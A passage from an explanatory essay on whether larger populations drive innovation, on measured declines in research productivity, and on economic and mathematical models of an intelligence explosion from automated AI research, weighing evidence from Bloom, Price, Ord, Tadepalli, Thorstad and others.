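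Results elsewhere depend on how people get their food. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Tool use as adaptation* found that among North American hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population did.

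Derex and Mesoudi defend the hypothesis by arguing that the relevant population is everyone who shares information. A small band with many neighbours may therefore belong to a large population, and studies that treat it as isolated are not fair tests. They also think that risk gives people a reason to make elaborate tools, while population size limits what they can maintain. Both points are reasonable, but the first makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Researchers can rarely measure contact between prehistoric groups, so they can always attribute a failed prediction to contact that nobody counted.

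The effect of population also depends on how complexity is defined. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) replaced the models' usual definition with Herbert Simon's, under which a thing is complex when its parts interact in complicated ways. Population then had a much smaller effect. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a 2025 paper, finds the research as a whole similarly mixed. Cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, but music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations.

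### From an afternoon to three thousand years

Each participant in Gothenburg took 20 to 35 minutes, so a chain of five "generations" took less than three hours. Five generations of farmers span more than a century, and the domestication of wheat took perhaps a hundred generations or more. No experiment has included a skill that takes ten years to learn, a famine that kills everyone who has that skill, or a tool whose benefits appear only after its inventor dies.

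Högberg and his colleagues add that the participants were mostly students who had learned some physics at school, worked on a screen and did not depend on the wheel for food. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* accepts that conclusions about what cumulative culture requires depend partly on the task, and recommends varying the task deliberately. The difference between the knot and plane results is a good reason to do so.

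Even so, the experiments show that technology can improve with no change in anyone's ability, and that how people share ideas can matter as much as how many people there are. Both could have been true of early farmers too. But the experiments can't establish whether these effects explain most of what happened, because a group of 16 is too small to show what happens when a population grows from five million to five hundred million.

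None of these experiments deliberately varied the ability of the group's members, so they cannot show whether a society would gain more from doubling its number of inventors or from making the existing ones more able.

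## Research effort and results in the modern era

The record of modern science and industry comes closer than any experiment could to showing what happens when a society keeps adding inventors for a century, because scientists sign and date their papers and firms report what they spend on research.

### Three centuries of doubling

In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the number of papers as a rough index of scientific activity. The number of papers on determinants and matrices, two topics in algebra, doubled every 11.8 years between 1760 and 1880, after which new papers appeared at a roughly constant rate. Price attributed both patterns to the number of people working in a field. He argued that a field grows exponentially while its activity attracts new workers, and produces a steady number of papers a year once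 it stops gaining them.

Outstanding advances by individuals hardly changed Price's curves. This fits the view that science grew through numbers rather than ability, but it is weak evidence, because Price gave every paper equal weight. A great discovery would affect his count only if it led to more papers.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, reported that the literature and workforce of science had both doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing a little less than a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, in nearly 300 years. *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) reported a similar pace for the number of journals, whose growth Hanson cited. World population grew only about sixfold in those three centuries, so most of the growth in the workforce came from a larger share of people doing science.

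Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price knew this growth could not last. Price thought the leading countries had begun to fall behind their earlier growth rate around 1950, and he expected the pattern to break down there within 30 to 45 years, though developing countries might sustain growth in the world total. *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024) describes the growth since then as explosive and contrary to his warnings. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) puts the long-run growth of publications at 4.1 percent a year, a doubling every 17 years.

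Patents show a similar pattern. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) finds that the number of US patents has grown exponentially, but more slowly since about 1860. The number of distinct technology codes on those patents grew linearly until 1980. None of these series has the ever-shorter doubling times of hyperbolic growth.

### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

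Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with measured improvements, because the number of papers about a technology can grow even when the technology doesn't improve. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

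They had set out the method in a working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017):

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of male college graduates. A firm that spends $100 million when such graduates earn an average of $50,000 counts as 2,000 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. The method adjusts for talent if firms pay less able researchers less. The medical case in the table uses the number of clinical trial publications instead of spending.

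| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18 times | down 18 times |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23 times | down 52 times |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5.3 times | down 12 times |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7 times | up about 1.7 times |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | up 9 times | down 5 times |
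| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 16 times | down 23 times |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23 times | down 41 times |

The figure for chips depends on whose research spending is counted. Other ways of adding up the industry's research give a fall by a factor of between 8 and 26, and an unfinished draft by Bloom and colleagues from January 2017 gave a factor of 75, compared with 18 in later versions. The fall itself is therefore much more certain than its size.

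Progress in crops is easier to measure than progress in telephones because an ear of corn is more or less the same as it was fifty years ago, while a telephone is a different product, as Clancy points out in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year. Research effort rose much faster than yields, except for cotton when the count includes research on pests and weeds.

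In medicine, the decline was not continuous. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier before it becomes harder. Publications are a doubtful measure of effort, because if researchers now spread the same work over more papers, the decline looks steeper than it was.

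Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the whole economy has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that period, while the growth rate of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell by less than half. If each technology got harder to improve but new ones made up for it, as when electricity replaced steam, the decline should not appear in economy-wide figures.

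Foreign research doesn't explain the decline either. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019, online appendix) report that the number of researchers in China, Russia and the OECD's mostly rich member countries grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. At that rate, the number doubles in about 23 years, which is slower than Price's rate but much faster than productivity grew.

### Percentages or bushels

By this definition, research productivity falls whenever a fixed number of researchers no longer produces a fixed percentage improvement. The OECD describes the choice of metric as the main issue in the dispute over the article. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, the writer asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

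Suppose a team adds 2 bushels an acre to corn yields every year. Growth is 2 percent when the yield is 100 bushels and 1 percent when it reaches 200, so the team's measured productivity halves even though it still adds 2 bushels a year.

This objection matters greatly for chips but little elsewhere. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number added per researcher each year rose more than 150,000-fold. But corn yields only about doubled, so the bushels added per seed researcher still fell more than twentyfold. US productivity roughly tripled, and the yearly gain per researcher fell more than tenfold even in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues measured new drugs by number rather than as a percentage and still found a fivefold decline per researcher. They concede that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting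 harder to achieve?"

Harder problems are only one possible cause of the decline. Established firms may do more research just to defend their markets, and drug companies may repeat one another's dead ends. But Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, which suggests that people have to learn more before they can add anything new.

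The measure also can't show whether researchers became more able. If chip designers had become twice as able since 1971 while their problems became 36 times as hard, research productivity would still have fallen 18-fold.

### Have papers become less disruptive?

Citations provide another way to judge what research achieves. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index. The index rests on the idea that a disruptive paper leads people to stop citing the work it was built on. For the five years after publication,

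CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

The score is (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*), where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. If *F* is 6 and *B* and *R* are both 2, the score is 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

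*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced this fall to faulty records. When a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. A software bug had dropped 972,161 papers with that score from a chart in the 2023 article, but they remained in the averages. Such records become rarer over time, and without them the decline almost disappears for papers and shrinks for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers listed without references in a similar open database and found that 93 did have them.

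Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, blame the open database, which included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides that are not expected to cite earlier research. Their own database contained 48 of the 100 papers and had the references for 45 of them. When they applied their critics' correction to their own data, the disruptiveness index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as large as the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

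Some of the decline is probably real, since it remains after the critics' own correction, but it is much smaller than it first appeared. In the physical sciences, the uncorrected average had fallen from 0.36 to about zero. The index is also a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a field can improve steadily through papers that build on earlier work and cite it. A more useful finding from 2023 is that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers rose sharply.

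### Jones's equation

The equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, can describe this pattern. In its usual modern form, it is

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology and d*A*/d*t* is how much it improves in a year. *L* is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets their initial productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda), which Kremer calls ψ, describes how research output changes when more people work in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some duplicate one another's work or because later recruits are less able.

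The exponent β (beta), which is 1 minus Kremer's φ, describes how much harder improvement becomes as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, like the team with its 2 bushels. If β is above 1, they add less each year. If β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, and growth explodes even with a fixed number of researchers.

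Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, β is 7 percent divided by 35 percent, or 0.2. For the US economy, the working paper gives 3.4, and the online appendix gives 2.5 or 2.6 with other wage measures. The chip industry therefore has unusually mild diminishing returns. After each doubling of density, it needs only about 15 percent more researchers to keep density growing at the same rate. Its research productivity still fell 18-fold because density has doubled more than 20 times. The whole economy would need about six to ten times as many researchers to maintain its growth rate after its productivity doubled once.

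There is no agreed value for λ. Bloom and colleagues also tried 3/4, and note that it could be lower in the short run than in the long run, since a sudden expansion probably causes more duplication than a gradual one. Steady growth reveals only the ratio of the two exponents:

growth rate of *A* = (λ / β) × growth rate of *L*

If the number of researchers grows by 4.5 percent a year and technology by 1.5 percent, the ratio of λ to β is one third. λ could be 1 and β 3, or λ could be 0.5 and β 1.5. Kremer's long-run estimates, in this notation, were 6/5 for λ and 3/5 for β, a ratio of 2. One reason for the difference is that he counted everybody, not just researchers. Population grew by only 1 percent a year in his calculation, so each additional person had to account for much more progress.

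### Twice as many people or twice the speed

Suppose that 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year and that λ is 0.75. Doubling their number multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.75, or 1.68, raising it to about 3.4 percent. Reaching 4 percent would take about 2,500 researchers. If the number then stays at 2,000, the gain is temporary. With β at 3, growth falls back to 2 percent within about seven years.

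Price's work suggests one reason why λ might be low. He thought that about half of all papers came from the square root of the number of authors, or 1,000 people in a country with a million publishing scientists. If the country doubled its scientists, this productive core would grow only to 1,414, an increase of 41 percent. If all the important results came from the core, λ would be 0.5. (Paul Nicholls tested the square-root rule in 1988 and found that it fitted poorly, so this is only an illustration.)

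If the original 1,000 researchers and all their experiments ran twice as fast, one calendar year would contain two years of ordinary research, so the yearly improvement would double at first, whatever the value of λ. There would be no extra people to duplicate work, and no laboratory would have to hire anyone less able.

If researchers think faster but nothing else speeds up, the gain is smaller. Doubling their thinking speed would cut the earlier example, a project with 30 days of thought and 10 days of waiting, from 40 days to 25. That is 1.6 times faster, slightly less than the 1.68 from doubling the number of people. Estimates of λ come from periods when the number of researchers changed but their thinking speed, as far as anyone knows, did not. They therefore can't be used to predict what faster-thinking researchers would achieve, which is a problem for any model that adds AI labour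 to *L*.

### Running to stay at the same speed

Results have accelerated little in the modern era. Chip density grew at about the same percentage rate for more than forty years, and the growth rate of US income per head has been stable or falling since 1870. American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years a decade after 1950. Progress shows a dramatic speed-up only when measured in absolute gains, such as transistors per chip.

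Research effort, on the other hand, grew 23-fold from its 1930s level. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in the 1930s, the US economy's productivity would have grown 23 times as fast. Instead, it grew at roughly the old rate, because the extra researchers mostly made up for the decline in what each one achieved. They were still needed to keep growth from slowing. In Jones's equation with β at 3, if the number of researchers stayed fixed, a technology that improves by 2 percent a year would improve by only 0.5 percent a year after half a century.

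Countries cannot keep expanding research this way indefinitely, because the share of people who do research can only rise so far and population no longer grows in response to better technology. Making researchers faster or more able could in principle substitute for adding more of them. But if researchers did become faster or more able during the last century, the problems must have become harder by more than the measured fall in research productivity.

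## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Over the last century, research has needed more and more people to keep up the same pace. If AI systems could do the research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people, and better systems could build still better ones. Computer scientists have modeled this loop with equations since the 1980s, and economists have recently begun to do so too. Most of these models describe machine researchers becoming more numerous or faster, while few describe them becoming more capable.

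### Solomonoff's growing research community

Chalmers traced the speed explosion to an article by Ray Solomonoff, but the equations in that article are about numbers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that the price of computing halves every four years while people do all the research. Once a machine can do a scientist's work, a society can buy more of them. When the machines match the human computer science community, the total research effort has doubled, so he let the price halve in two years instead of four. His equations are

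d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

(d*x*/d*t*) / *x* = 0.173 × *c*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, with the human community set to 1. The variable *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on machines. The constant 0.173 makes *x* double every four years when *c* is 1. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending adds more machine researchers, and the larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate.

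In Solomonoff's model, the research community becomes infinitely large after about four and a half years if one year's spending on machines, at the starting price, would buy a second community. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff guessed that the 11 years would begin around 2025, when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

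The acceleration in Solomonoff's model comes from adding more minds. He wrote in an afterthought that one large machine should outperform many separate ones because its parts could share everything, while human colleagues have to put their thoughts into words. His equations don't include this possible gain in ideas per hour.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford restates the argument in terms of speed. This gives the series Yudkowsky described, in which the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

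Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In the chip industry, each doubling of density needed about 15 percent more research than the last. If the same increase is added to the model, the second doubling takes 1.15 years and the third about eight months, and the series ends after 4.7 years instead of 4. A decline in research productivity like the 18-fold fall in the chip industry would therefore barely delay the explosion. If returns to research were as poor as in the US economy as a whole, the second doubling would take more than ten years and the third more than fifty, so no explosion would occur.

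Waiting for physical work, such as building a chip factory, is a more serious obstacle. The table gives the year each doubling is complete under three assumptions. In the last column, each round includes three months of manufacturing that faster thinking cannot shorten, and the first round has 21 months of thinking.

| Doublings completed | No limit on speed | No round under three months | Three months of waiting in every round |
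|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 5.25 | 6.00 |

If no doubling can take less than three months, computers double in speed five times by the end of year four. That is a 32-fold gain, compared with fourfold if people had kept doubling the speed every two years. From then on, speed grows 16-fold every year. This growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite. If every round includes the wait, computers double in speed only three times by the end of year four, an eightfold gain.

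In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much feedback a singularity needs. In his model, computers add to the world's knowledge at a rate that depends on their total computing power, and knowledge in turn makes computers more powerful. He first assumed that each discovery multiplies computing power, then decided this was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. If total computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if each computer's power and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In this version, neither faster machines nor more machines alone cause a singularity.

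A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), considers a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to a fixed power. A power of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, but any power even slightly above 1 makes the quantity infinite in a finite time. With a power of 2, this happens at time 1, and with a power of 1.01, it happens at time 100.

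### AI labour in the equation for ideas

Economists start from Jones's equation, in which progress depends on the number of researchers *L* and the level of technology *A*. To describe automated research, they let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, or how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies. If *C* is the computing power available to run AI researchers, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Replacing *L*^λ in the equation with *C*^λ × *A*^λ gives

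d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

With *C* fixed, growth is hyperbolic when the last exponent is above 1, that is, when λ is greater than β. More efficient software supplies more labour, but parallel researchers duplicate some work and each further improvement is harder to find. The loop accelerates if the extra labour outweighs both losses.

Suppose that efficiency doubles in the first year and λ is 0.75. If β is 0.6, efficiency reaches infinity after 10.1 years. If β is 0.9, growth slows, and once efficiency has risen tenfold, it takes 17 months to double. A fairly small error in β can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

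Researchers usually report the result as the ratio λ/β, the returns to software research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and acceleration requires a ratio above 1. If λ is 1, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the US economy, but neither ratio measures the returns for AI software.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined how quickly research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a chance of about 60 percent that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than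 one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates are partly judgments, since the range of returns includes values that lead to an explosion and values that lead to a slowdown.

Software is only one of the possible loops. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also considers AI that improves chip technology, as in Solomonoff's article, and AI that helps produce more chips. Producing more chips of the same design adds machine researchers without making any of them faster or more able. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) treats AI as one sector of an economy whose sectors help one another to innovate. Other loops could then strengthen one that is too weak to produce explosive growth by itself, for example by making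 chips cheaper or creating more wealth to pay for research.

### Can enough beginners replace an expert?

These models multiply computing power by efficiency, which treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, both for students and for many copies of a weak AI system.

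His own model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on AI's tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one reduces the value of the others.

With Tadepalli's figures, even unlimited computing power raises research output only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold. Limited computing power also restricts output. If the available computers do as much work as 2,000 researchers and there are 1,000 human researchers, total output can never exceed that of 3,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do.

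A sustained explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to rise quickly enough, and Tadepalli calculates a return for each. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Margin | Best estimate of the return | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
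| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. They did in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent. No runs exploded in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The efficiency figure is close to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but the agreement is only limited support because all these researchers rely on a few studies of past algorithms.

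Capability in Tadepalli's model is closer to intelligence than efficiency is, because it measures what a machine can do at all, but it cannot exceed 100 percent of a fixed list of tasks. The model cannot represent a machine that is better at a task than any number of people.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord argues more generally that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that would bring more progress. No one has yet adequately modelled the loop that Good described.

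He also questions whether accelerating growth must reach infinity. In equations where *A* is raised to a fixed power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, but this result depends on the choice of formula. If *A* grows at the rate *A* × log *A*, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, yet *A* is finite at every date.

Such an equation could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Henrich's model of copying gives the same kind of growth for a similar reason. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought this equation more plausible than one that reaches infinity, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But small amounts of duplicated effort or extra difficulty would remove the effect. If this were the only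 case between exponential and infinite growth, it would therefore hardly matter.

The intermediate case becomes much more likely once the model includes the generation time, the calendar time that one round of improvement takes. A differential equation lets every improvement help with the next one instantly. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do any research, and this may take months. Let *T*ₙ be the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

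*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and

Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite.

If the rounds of improvement take infinite time in total, only finitely many happen before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite improvement. If the total time is finite, infinitely many rounds fit into it, and their gains can add up to infinity even if they shrink towards zero.

For example, if the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is about 100.6 years, and *A* becomes infinite at the end of it even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A*. Whether there is a singularity can therefore depend more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each one improves *A*.

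Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to make capability infinite in a finite time. Suppose each round takes one year, and AI's capability is multiplied by 2 in the first year, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. Its doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and then six weeks, and after four years it is 32,768 times as capable. If the pattern continues, its capability will still be finite after any number of years.

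### Ord's expected phases

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that people or machines can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But these loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and they probably run out of improvements quickly. Better methods for a model's main training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all these times, but each probably has some minimum.

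If every round improves AI by the same proportion, this leads to a sequence of phases.

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research | Exponential, at a human pace |
| 1 | AI does more of the work and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI does all the research, and rounds are as short as they can be | Exponential, at a machine pace |
| 3 | Few improvements remain | Growth slows and levels off |

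Progress accelerates in phase 1 because rounds finish sooner, while the improvement per round stays the same. The speedup would come partly from faster thinking and partly from faster training and testing. The result looks more like one of Hanson's jumps between growth modes than like the doomsday equation.

Progress could plateau well below the limits of intelligence because of the constraints of silicon chips or neural networks, or because the training data lack information about some subjects. The plateau could also be so high that a hyperbola describes most of the rise well. Ord adds that none of this makes the process safe. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year without any change in the shape of the curve.

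*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle eventually limits the acceleration. In its model, several laboratories that share improvements can together sustain an acceleration even if none of them could do so alone. An observer who measured only the loop inside one company might therefore underestimate the acceleration.

### Infinite scores on finite tests

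The models measure an AI system's capability with a number, but there is no agreed scale. If one scale is the logarithm of another, the same progress can be exponential on one and a straight line on the other. Ord shows that switching between these scales can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity, since a number and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

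In other cases, the same improvement can be infinite on one scale and finite on another. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 hours of work, then one in every 1,000, then one in every 10,000. If it stops making mistakes altogether, the average time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100 percent. The infinity comes from measuring reliability as time between failures and does not imply unlimited power.

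Ord considers METR's time horizon to be a measure of this kind. An infinite horizon would mean a system does every task of the tested sort perfectly, whatever its length. Such a system might still be poor at learning on the job, or at creative work, whose results are hard to score. This weakens Tadepalli's estimate for capability, which is based on the assumption that the time horizon indicates how quickly the share of research tasks AI can't do is shrinking.

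### Thinking without enough computers

Adding machine researchers does not add computers for their experiments. Whether that stops the loop of AI improving AI depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of either holds back research, while above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

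Suppose that thinking and experiments start out equally important, and the amount of thinking rises a thousandfold while computing power for experiments stays the same. Research output less than doubles if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, but rises about 266-fold if it is 2.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two substitute for each other well. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments need more computing power as the leading AI systems get larger, they are strong complements. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers can learn enough about large systems from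 small experiments.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests a way around the shortage. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so further improvements could make both progressively faster, even though training a system from scratch now takes months. This is plausible for experiments of a fixed size, but the improvements help less if researchers have to run ever larger ones.

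Tadepalli's 2026 estimate does not settle the matter. He uses an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, but the computing power in his model only runs the AI researchers, and he says the model excludes shortages of computing power for experiments or training. Including them would presumably lower his 49 percent estimate. On the other hand, he holds computing power fixed, and companies may well add more during an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that slow growth in training data could also hold back software.

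### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad doubts that intelligence would keep accelerating until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, not just a demonstration that it is possible. He gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, hardware is running into physical limits, and large gains in computing have brought much smaller gains in performance.

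The models already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as Thorstad acknowledges for some of them. The important question is whether β is larger than λ, which the existence of diminishing returns does not settle. Thorstad argues that machines would not escape diminishing returns, because although they may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, the easy discoveries run out for every kind of researcher. This seems right, and it explains why β should be positive, but it does not show that β is large.

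His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. He says that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. That limit is too strict for research in general, because people can move to the tasks that machines cannot do and can sometimes get by with less of a scarce input. In Tadepalli's model, 90 percent automation allows a speedup of at most about 370 times. But a task that machines never learn would still eventually end the acceleration.

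The last argument is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, which found that computing power had grown exponentially while performance had grown only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips also rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

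The straight line for chess and Go depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord points out that steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in those odds. Choosing a scale doesn't settle which description is more natural, so Thorstad's evidence doesn't show that intelligence grows slowly. But it doesn't support the idea of an intelligence explosion either, since defenders of that idea have not agreed on a better measure.

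Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes the evidence philosophers have used. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped design the first computers, with an average person, who designed none. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. It also shows a difference in the ability to design computers, which is not the same as intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but designed no computers.

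Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether a curve ever reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape. This limits what sceptics can infer from a slow start and what enthusiasts can infer from a fast one. It matters less for Thorstad's claim about sustained growth, which would fail if the acceleration stopped early, whatever the formula implied about infinity.

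### The loop in 2026

A narrower and more useful question is whether AI now speeds up its own development enough to keep accelerating without more people or computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks this feedback loop into steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its steps. Adding the direct effect of existing algorithms on further discoveries gives the total feedback. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes new improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster.

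To compare this condition with data, they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They find that for acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, which is less than the fourfold gain needed.

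On this estimate, AI speeds up AI research today, but the effect would fade if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reports about their own work. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Algorithms have improved quickly. The computing power needed to train a system as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026, but people did most of that work, with growing numbers of computers.

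They also distinguish narrow from broad ability. AI systems could become very good at making training more efficient without becoming much better at other valuable work, so the loop could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. Progress could also stop if it came to depend on kinds of research that require more than those skills.

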